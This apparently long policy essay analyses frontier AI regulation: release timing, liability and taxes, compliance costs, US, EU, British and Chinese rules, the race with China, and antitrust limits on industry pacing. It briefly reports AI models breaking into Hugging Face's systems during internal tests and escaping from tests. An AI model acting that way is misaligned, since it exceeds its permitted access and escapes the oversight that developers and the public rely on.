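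These long delays depend partly on the generous assumption that the old technology starts out just as productive as the new one, so sectors lose nothing at first by waiting. If a new AI model is already much better than what people use, sectors lose more by waiting.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) disputes this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Laboratory tests can reveal whether a drug is poisonous, but it is harder to test in advance how chatbots will affect students' motivation or how a social media algorithm will change people's behaviour. If a harm appears only when many people use a product, a regulator who delays its release learns nothing about the harm and gives up the benefits.

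A regulator's decision can change if it can learn from a release and withdraw the model. Suppose a model brings a benefit of 1 per period and has a 30% chance of causing a harm of 4 per period. It loses 0.2 per period on average, so a regulator that can't learn from the release should ban it. But if the first period reveals whether the model is harmful and the regulator can then withdraw it, there is a 70% chance of keeping the benefit of 1 in the second period. The expected total over two periods is −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, so the regulator should allow the release at once.

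Now suppose that tests could reveal the harm without a release. If the tests were perfect, the regulator could wait one period, avoid the early loss and expect 0.7. Waiting is better if the tests catch more than about 78% of harmful models. If they catch fewer, the regulator learns more from a release.

If nobody can withdraw the model, releasing it would lose 0.2 in both periods, and the regulator would do better to refuse. Gans finds that a small release can still be worthwhile in some cases where release is irreversible, because it provides information while limiting the damage.

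Gans' argument is strongest for harms that develop gradually and that a company can stop, such as a chatbot that makes students lazy. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Testers can look for that ability before release, and a regulator can't wait for an attack to learn about the danger. Regulators also learn slowly about rare harms, since they can infer little about a 1% risk from a few months without incident after a release.

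Governments can make learning from a release less harmful by preparing for problems. Gans suggests investing in cybersecurity, tools against misinformation and several approaches to building AI, so that people have an alternative if the dominant one proves harmful.

### Why a tax may not be enough

Economists' usual remedy for an externality is to make the company pay for the harm it causes. The liability formula of Choi and colleagues applies this idea, assuming that the company and society agree about the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues examine what happens when they don't. Even leading AI researchers disagree. Geoffrey Hinton has warned of threats to humanity, while Yann LeCun has dismissed such fears as overblown.

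Suppose, as another invented example, that a model would earn its developer $3 billion and might cause $100 billion of harm. The regulator thinks the chance of harm is 5%, and the developer sincerely thinks it is 1%. If the developer has to pay for any harm, it expects to pay $1 billion and releases the model. The regulator expects $5 billion of harm and would have blocked the release.

The regulator could make the developer pay five times the actual harm, but a more cautious developer that already agreed with the regulator would then expect to pay $25 billion. It would hold back even a model worth $10 billion, twice the expected harm. To avoid this, the regulator would have to base each developer's charge on its beliefs, and developers could pretend to be more worried than they were to pay less.

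A tax before release, based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm, avoids part of this problem but doesn't lead developers to test on the right number of people. An optimistic developer is more confident that a test will lead to a profitable release, so it values the test more and exposes more people to the risk.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator control the release directly. If the regulator thinks the danger is low enough, it allows a full release. Otherwise, it restricts the developer to a test with a limited number of users, and uses the results to decide whether to allow a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the model. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. The rule also works when a company can't pay for all the harm, as long as officials can enforce the limits.

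Some developers already limit releases voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model through Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as an example of a limited-release test. A developer couldn't drop a legal limit when a rival moved faster, as it could a voluntary one.

Guerreiro and colleagues judge what is best for society by the regulator's beliefs, so their rule will be too strict if the regulator overestimates the danger. They acknowledge that charging developers for harm can work well when developers know much more than regulators and the two broadly agree about the danger. A limited test helps only if it can reveal the harm without causing it. In their model, the rule for an irreversible release is simpler. The regulator should allow it if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm and forbid it otherwise.

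### What AI has brought so far

Controlled studies have found large gains in particular jobs. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer support workers. Those with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour, and the least experienced improved by 34%. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), professionals using ChatGPT finished writing tasks about 40% faster and produced better work.

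The effects on whole careers and economies are less clear. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) followed 25,000 Danish workers and found that chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time, with no significant change in earnings or hours. These studies used much weaker models than those of late 2026, so they may understate current gains.

Forecasts of AI's economic benefits vary widely. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) predicted that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. McKinsey predicted that AI and other automation would add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points to US growth every year until 2040, a forecast that Acemoglu and Lensman use in an example. A regulator who believed McKinsey would expect much greater losses from delay than one who believed Acemoglu.

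Productivity figures also leave out what people gain from free products. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that generative AI was worth $97 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it, or about $8 billion a month. This is the value of having any generative AI. Delaying one new model by a month would cost consumers only a fraction of the $8 billion, because they could keep using the old ones.

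### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates of compliance costs are those the European Commission made in 2021, before the European Union's AI Act took effect. The Commission expected the Act's requirements for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, such as software that screens job applicants, to cost €6,000 to €7,000. Checking compliance could cost another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to roughly 5 to 9% of the system's value.

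A study for the Commission estimated that a company would pay much more if it had to set up a quality management system from scratch, between €193,000 and €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to the same technology-funded think tank as Ambrose's employer, used these figures to argue that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000 and cut its profits by 40%. Researchers behind the study objected that many companies already had such a system and wouldn't have to pay for it again.

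Whichever estimate is right, fixed costs weigh more on small companies. An expense of €330,000 is 3.3% of a year's sales for a company that sells €10 million, but only about 0.1% of the cost of a €300 million training run. Evidence from Europe's privacy law, which took effect in 2018, fits this pattern. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) found that the law reduced the profits of affected companies by about 8% on average but had little effect on the largest technology companies.

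Legal uncertainty can also discourage companies from developing products. Gans cites a study of medical implants in which patenting fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. Patents are an imperfect measure of useful inventions, and some of the lost products might have been unsafe, but a regulator should still take a fall that large seriously.

These figures support exempting small companies from expensive general requirements. They offer less reason to exempt frontier developers from safety tests, because paperwork costs those developers little compared with training. Frontier developers lose more by waiting for permission, and no study has measured how much the public would lose if a frontier model arrived three months later.

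## Which rules have governments chosen, and how has the wish to win shaped them?

As of early December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or Britain requires a frontier developer to get official approval before releasing a model. One reason is that nobody knows what the delay would cost. Another is that each government wants AI companies at home, for the money and influence they bring, and fears that strict rules would drive them away.

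A rule can discourage premature release by reducing the reward for being first, by making the developer pay for more of the harm, or by letting outsiders see how carefully the developer tested. Most of the rules governments have chosen do only the last.

### How governments compete

In regulatory competition, governments adjust their rules to attract or keep companies and investment. A government that loosens its rules may gain jobs and taxes, while much of the harm from a careless release would fall on people elsewhere. California, for example, has about 12% of the US population, so it would suffer about 12% of any harm that spread evenly across the country, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. If every government reasons this way, they can all end up with weaker rules and about the same share of the industry as before.

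A company usually can't escape a rule on AI by moving, because such rules apply wherever it sells its models, but it can threaten to withhold its products. In July 2024 Meta said it wouldn't release its next models that handle images as well as text in the EU, because it found the regulatory environment there unpredictable. A large market can resist such threats better than a small one, since a company loses more by staying out. A large market's rules can also spread, because following the strictest rule everywhere may be cheaper for a company than building a different product for each place.

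In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the state sue over such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53.

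### The United States turns to "winning the race"

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first US attempt to oversee frontier models directly. An executive order instructs federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress, but the next president can cancel it. Biden's order used a defence production law to require developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and to share the results of their safety tests.

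Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, and three days later told agencies to remove policies that might hold back American AI. The order had given officials more information, but it hadn't made developers delay releases or pay for harm, so revoking it did little to change how much a company could gain by releasing early. But officials lost their only routine source of test results that developers had to provide.

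In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), Trump's science adviser described the plan as "a strategy for winning the AI race" with three pillars: innovation, infrastructure and international partnerships. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The administration still wanted testing as long as it didn't slow companies down, so the plan called for cutting "red tape" but also asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

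### The attempt to override state laws

While the federal government withdrew, states passed their own laws. The state with the most to lose acted first, contrary to what a simple theory of regulatory competition would predict. The administration and its allies in Congress then tried to stop the states through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

The first attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium, which its supporters cut to five years as a compromise. The Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Arbel and Tokson describe how supporters had promoted it by citing rivalry with China. One advertisement read "we can't let China get the upper hand", and a lobbyist argued that different rules in each state would slow the country down. That November, Republican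 lawmakers circulated similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

On 11 December 2025, Trump acted without Congress and issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and says that to win, its companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to deny those states part of their funding under a $42 billion broadband programme.

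Only Congress or a court can override a state law, so the executive order works mainly by threatening states that pass or keep safety laws with lawsuits and the loss of federal money. The order also told officials to write a proposal for Congress, but barred them from recommending that Congress override state laws on child safety. The White House (2026) later proposed a *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which Congress has not enacted.

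The complaint about 50 different sets of state rules has some merit, particularly for start-ups, which can't afford lawyers for every state. It is weaker against frontier safety laws, because the states that have passed them largely copied one another, and the laws impose their main duties only on very large companies.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and requires the most of those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and decide when to use or release a model. They must review the framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill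 or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it. This rule would have applied to a case like Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

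New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027, with the same thresholds as California's law and similar duties. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's, without the ban and with much lower fines. Like California, New York considered banning dangerous releases but chose instead to require developers to describe them.

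Illinois passed a third law in 2026, and two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act. The table draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison.

| | California | New York | Illinois | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation, for each day it continues |
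| Independent audit | No | No | Yes | Yes, by licensed auditors |

California and the federal draft shorten the deadline to 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly gets more time. The state laws count most types of incident as critical only if they have already killed or injured someone or destroyed property. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems without injuring anyone, so a breach like that might not count. The federal draft doesn't require actual harm, which would make it more useful for learning from near misses.

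The fines are tiny next to the rewards for speed. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in enough revenue to cover a $3 million fine roughly every 23 minutes. The fines punish companies for failing to publish, report or keep to a published framework. They don't rise with the harm a model causes, whereas liability would.

State laws can still discourage early release if the published information changes what customers, investors or officials do. A developer also risks a fine if it meets a launch date by skipping tests it promised in its framework. But each developer writes its own framework. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, observes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its practices only in general terms. A careful company that makes detailed promises has more of them to break than one that promises almost nothing,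 so the law could slightly penalise the careful company.

### Thirty days for the government

The Trump administration began to take AI's dangers more seriously in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. On 2 June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), his administration's first order on examining frontier models before release.

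Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before giving it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run essential services. The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen their defences. *The Oracle's Gambit* analyses a similar head start for defenders.

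Developers don't have to take part, and the order rules out using it to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and that some people in the industry wanted 14.

The length of the review matters because a leading model may stay ahead for only about four months. A company that took part alone could lose a quarter of that time to a 30-day review and three quarters to a 90-day one. If every leading developer took part, each would wait about as long as the others and lose much less of its lead. A company therefore loses the most from a voluntary review, and is most tempted to leave it, when its rivals stay out.

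The review covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not catch a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and little about it is public. In September a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework behind the reviews, objecting to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). Keeping the tests secret makes sense because attackers could learn from them, but secrecy is harder to defend for the rules about who gets access and when, since a company could use early access to get ahead of its competitors.

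Ten days after the order, the government acted much more forcefully. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to forbid Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. Anthropic couldn't easily separate foreign users from Americans, so in practice it had to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock calls this a "de facto licensing regime". Later Fable models reached the public.

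This intervention threatened the reward for being first, because a company can't profit from a model it has to withdraw. But a developer can't plan around a power that it doesn't expect the government to use. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that officials had to improvise with laws written for other purposes and gave the company no fair hearing, and that Congress should give them clear authority. An unpredictable power may also give a company a reason to stay on good terms with the administration, which wouldn't necessarily make its models safer.

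### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of incidents in which models had escaped from tests, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

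Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and prevent it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
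- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

Banks use this design, in which a trader's manager, a risk department, auditors and the board are all supposed to catch the same mistake. It could have helped before the Hugging Face breach, because a separate team or outside auditor could have taken the two employees' warning about poor monitoring to OpenAI's board.

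The voluntary White House AI safety accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies already followed several of its recommendations. The accord also doesn't limit how fast they can develop or release models. In Gan's model, audits without a speed limit leave racing developers with as much reason to hurry as before.

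The accord may have more legal force than its signatories intended, because a company that advertises independent audits and doesn't carry them out could be deceiving its customers and investors. That risk depends on what each company tells the public about its controls, since the accord creates no duty that a court could enforce.

Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI and wasn't a signatory, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. Amodei also said that "we can win safely", according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Adopting the administration's language may be good politics in Washington, but in doing so he accepts winning as the goal.

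### What Congress might add

The Great American AI Act would go further than the accord by requiring audits. Each large developer would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of the law passing, and every six months after that, to check whether the developer complied with the law and managed catastrophic risks adequately. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors and could order extra audits after an incident.

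Licensing matters because the developer pays the auditor. Bullock warns that under Illinois's law, which has no licensing, auditors may compete for developers' business by being the least troublesome. Under the draft, federal officials could write rules against conflicts of interest and revoke a bad auditor's licence. But the draft doesn't make clear what happens when an auditor finds a developer's safeguards inadequate, so the developer might pay for the audit, hand over its documents and then ignore the findings.

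In return, the draft would suspend for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework proposed so far but opposes it as written, because courts might use the phrase "specifically regulating" to strike down many more state laws than the three on frontier safety. For example, a state rule requiring companies to design chatbots differently to protect children could count as regulating development.

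Senators have discussed a stronger bill. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. By mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

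Of these American proposals, only this one would directly affect both the reward for being first and the cost to a developer of causing harm. A company can't gain from rushing an unsafe model to market if the government then blocks it. A duty of care could also make it easier to hold a developer responsible for harm, if the final text let victims or officials sue.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. After the November elections, Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that many members of the new Congress wanted heavy regulation, but that any law would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers a light touch. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Londono, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the prospect of a veto as a chance for narrower rules.

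### The European Union delays some duties and keeps others

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Developers must document how they built a model, give businesses that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American thresholds. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

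A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, which apply to companies whether or not they sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company that matched Anthropic's third-quarter revenue every quarter for a year, 3% would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of sales. That is 2,000 times California's fine for a single violation, but much less than the $17 billion of revenue that a badly timed delay could cost in the earlier example. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw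 a model, which could shut it out of the whole European market. The Act can therefore reduce what a developer gains from releasing a careless model, but only after the model is released.

European leaders have become more worried about falling behind. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published an influential report for the Commission that blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's weakness in technology. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. It would postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery, the new date would be August 2028. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on those dates in May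 2026.

The Commission also proposed extending some of the concessions for small companies to firms with up to 750 employees. It presented the package as a way to make Europe more competitive, but it also had a practical reason for the delay. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and without a delay companies would have had to obey the rules before the standards were ready.

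The delay left the duties on frontier developers in place. The omnibus mostly helps businesses that use AI or build it into their products, many of them European. The largest general-purpose models come mainly from American and Chinese developers, so Europe gives up fewer jobs by regulating them. Regulatory competition would produce this difference in treatment, though the Commission could also defend it on safety grounds.

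The EU has done less to make developers pay for harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their cases in court. It said it saw no prospect of agreement. The announcement came in the same week that US Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders in Paris against excessive regulation, but the proposal had already been stuck for a long time.

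A separate directive on defective products will partly fill the gap. It covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless. But only individuals can claim, and only for losses such as injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data. A hospital couldn't claim for money it lost because criminals used an AI model to break into its computers.

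### Britain, China and the Paris Call

Britain has no general law on AI. It relies on existing regulators and on the AI Security Institute, which tests models that developers share voluntarily. The tests show officials what a model can do, but they don't change what developers gain by moving fast or lose if a model causes harm. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but ministers kept postponing the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they wanted to stay in step with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. This is one of the clearest cases of regulatory competition in AI, because the government had already decided that a law was needed.

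Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. About 300 services had completed this process by the end of 2024. A compulsory review makes every competitor wait, so it reduces the advantage of hurrying more than a voluntary one does. But officials look largely for political content, and the rules exempt models that a company uses only internally. China has also adjusted its rules to compete. The final rules were much softer than the first draft, which would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. In 2025 the national legislature dropped a comprehensive AI law from its plans for the year.

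A common minimum standard would stop governments from undercutting one another with weaker rules, but recent international agreements haven't created one. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. All G20 countries, including China, have endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding text backed by the United States that encourages light regulation and discourages new regulatory agencies. Countries that follow them would have a shared reason to keep their rules weak.

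### Would strict rules hand the lead to China?

American politicians of both parties have argued that falling behind China would be disastrous. Arbel and Tokson quote Vance's warning that if the United States paused to work on safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." They also quote Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, as saying that a country behind on AI would fall behind "everywhere".

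A careful version of the argument is compatible with taking safety seriously. American law binds companies that operate in the United States, and Chinese developers are only months behind. If a rule slows American companies while Chinese ones carry on, a dangerous model will still arrive at about the same time, but from a developer that may take fewer precautions. In the tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with far more malicious requests than American models did. An authoritarian government could also end up controlling the most capable systems.

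A lead also gives a developer time to be careful. A developer six months ahead can spend three months testing a model that worries it, but one only a month ahead can't do so without losing its lead. For this reason, in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, close races are the most dangerous when everyone's capabilities are public. If a regulator requires paperwork for today's fairly safe models that uses up the lead, developers may have no time to test dangerous ones later.

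#### Arbel and Tokson's reply

Arbel and Tokson answer that a lead in AI is worth having but is too small and temporary to justify giving up ordinary regulation. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but Arbel and Tokson see no comparable end to competition over AI, because the losing country can keep working and catch up. To win permanently, a country would have to use its advantage to conquer or disable its rival, which no politician openly proposes. Even very advanced AI might not protect the attacker from nuclear retaliation.

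They also argue that the leading country helps the one behind by moving faster. Chinese companies learn from published research and from "distillation", training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Spies could also steal the models themselves, especially if a company neglects security in its hurry.

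Arbel and Tokson worry most about safety. They think talk of a race either pressures companies to cut corners or gives them a convenient excuse to do so. It can also be self-fulfilling, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more. The United States already balances leadership against safety for medicines and cars. Arbel and Tokson want it to do the same for AI, and to lead by making products that are reliable as well as powerful.

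#### What can be said back

Even in a race with no finish line, a temporary lead can matter a great deal. If one country's models could find flaws in almost any software a few months before the other's, it could repair its own systems or break into its rival's before the rival was ready. Arbel and Tokson also acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips. They think AI is different because its advances are easier to copy. But training needs huge numbers of advanced chips, which are much harder to copy than an idea.

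The hardest case for Arbel and Tokson is AI that improves itself. If a better model helps its developer build the next one faster, a small lead could grow instead of disappearing. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up. They may be right, but a government that saw even a modest chance of a growing lead could reasonably make some sacrifices to stay ahead.

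The argument about self-fulfilling races also has a limit, because the United States can choose how it talks about AI but can't choose for China. American restraint might make Chinese leaders less hurried if they are mostly reacting to the United States, but calmer language in Washington will not stop them if they want to overtake American companies anyway. Arbel and Tokson don't show which is closer to the truth.

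#### Which rules would cost the lead?

Much of this disagreement depends on the rule. Suppose an American developer finishes a new model every six months and a Chinese rival matches each one six months later. If a review delays each American release by a month while the developer keeps training its next model, its lead in released models falls from six months to five and stays there.

If the developer can't start on the next model until the review ends, each model takes seven months instead of six. A rival that keeps to its own schedule catches up after six models, or three and a half years. But if the rival depends on copying American models, it slows down too, and the lead doesn't shrink. Arbel and Tokson's evidence of copying suggests real Chinese developers are somewhere in between.

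The China argument is therefore strongest against a rule that slows only American training, and weak against a short review before release. It is weaker still against the laws that the administration has tried hardest to override. California's law, for example, lets a company publish its report on the day it releases the model, so it need not delay the release. A rule that made developers protect their models from theft might slow them down but also preserve their lead, because stealing a model saves the thief months of work.

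Politicians can also want to win the race and still want binding rules. In May 2025 Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" without burdening developers with European-style regulation. By September 2026 he was negotiating the Senate bill that would let the government block an unsafe model.

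## Can rival companies lawfully agree to slow down?

Until a binding rule exists, a developer that wants the whole industry to slow down has to persuade its rivals. Each company may lawfully slow down on its own, and all of them may lobby for a law that slows everyone. But companies that promise one another to hold back their models could be breaking competition law, because cartels make the same kind of promise to keep prices high. How much this matters for safety depends on whether the companies need an agreement to slow down.

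### Slowing down without an agreement

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two firms that care only about profit would restrain themselves. In their model, each firm continuously chooses how fast to develop its AI, from a complete pause to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public institutions, rises at a fixed rate below that maximum. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A pause doesn't remove this risk immediately, because the AI already built remains dangerous until the threshold catches up.

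Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows as its own AI improves and shrinks as its rival's does. Firms can race, developing at full speed whatever happens, or pace, deliberately slowing development so that safety work and institutions can keep up. When two pacing firms are both at the threshold, they advance only as fast as the threshold rises. If one gets ahead, the other races to catch up, while the leader stops at some distance above the threshold and waits.

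Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, pacing is the only stable one when the risk is high, and either can last when the risk is in between.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose developing at full speed adds 40 percentage points to a firm's yearly profit growth, and its rival doing the same subtracts 30. Safety advances at half the maximum speed, and the yearly risk of disaster is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep to the threshold, their profits grow by 5% a year and there is no risk. So if the yearly risk from racing is below 5%, the extra growth outweighs the danger for the firms, and they would race even if they trusted each other completely.

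A firm in the lead loses more by slowing down alone. If it drops to half speed while its rival races to catch up, it gives up 20 percentage points of growth, so it will keep racing if its rival does unless the risk is above 20%. Between 5% and 20%, each firm matches what it expects the other to do, whether pacing or racing. At a risk of 10% and a discount rate of 15%, each firm is worth 10 times its current yearly profit if both pace, but 6.7 times if both race.

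Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If the threshold rose at 80% of the maximum speed, the two limits in this example would fall to 2% and 8%, and a 10% risk would rule out racing. But Fudenberg and Koh find that if the risk starts small and grows steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

An agreement is therefore most useful at moderate risk, where each firm would wait if it were confident that the other would too. At low risk, the firms would break a promise to pace unless somebody enforced it. "Low" here describes the danger to the firms' own profits. A 3% yearly risk of catastrophe would be appalling for the public, yet both firms in the example would still race. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they counted the losses to society.

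Secrecy makes pacing harder. In one version of the model, a firm can't see its rival's progress, or respond to it, until the rival deploys the result. In the invented example, a firm that secretly raced for six months while its rival kept to half speed would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. The longer the secret period, the more tempting it is to cheat. This version also assumes that an AI model creates no risk before deployment, which is too optimistic, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests.

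The model has only two firms, and both know exactly where the safety threshold is and how dangerous crossing it is. Real developers disagree on these points. A company that thinks current methods are safe has no reason to wait for one that doesn't, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a company that goes ahead is cheating or sincerely optimistic.

### The proposals of 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, but it was soon discussing a pause that all leading developers would share. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes an essay by the company's research institute on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. The institute expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also warned that a pause by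 one company would change who was in front without giving society more time to decide what to do.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had more than 1,300 signatures by late September.

In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI agents could become capable of shutting down the internet within as little as six months, and called on the industry to slow down together. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

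Amodei recognized the legal problem and wrote that it would help if the government mediated the talks between companies, and that it would at least need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and the White House accord that followed at the end of the month did not limit the pace of AI development.

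In November Amodei turned from talks between companies to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

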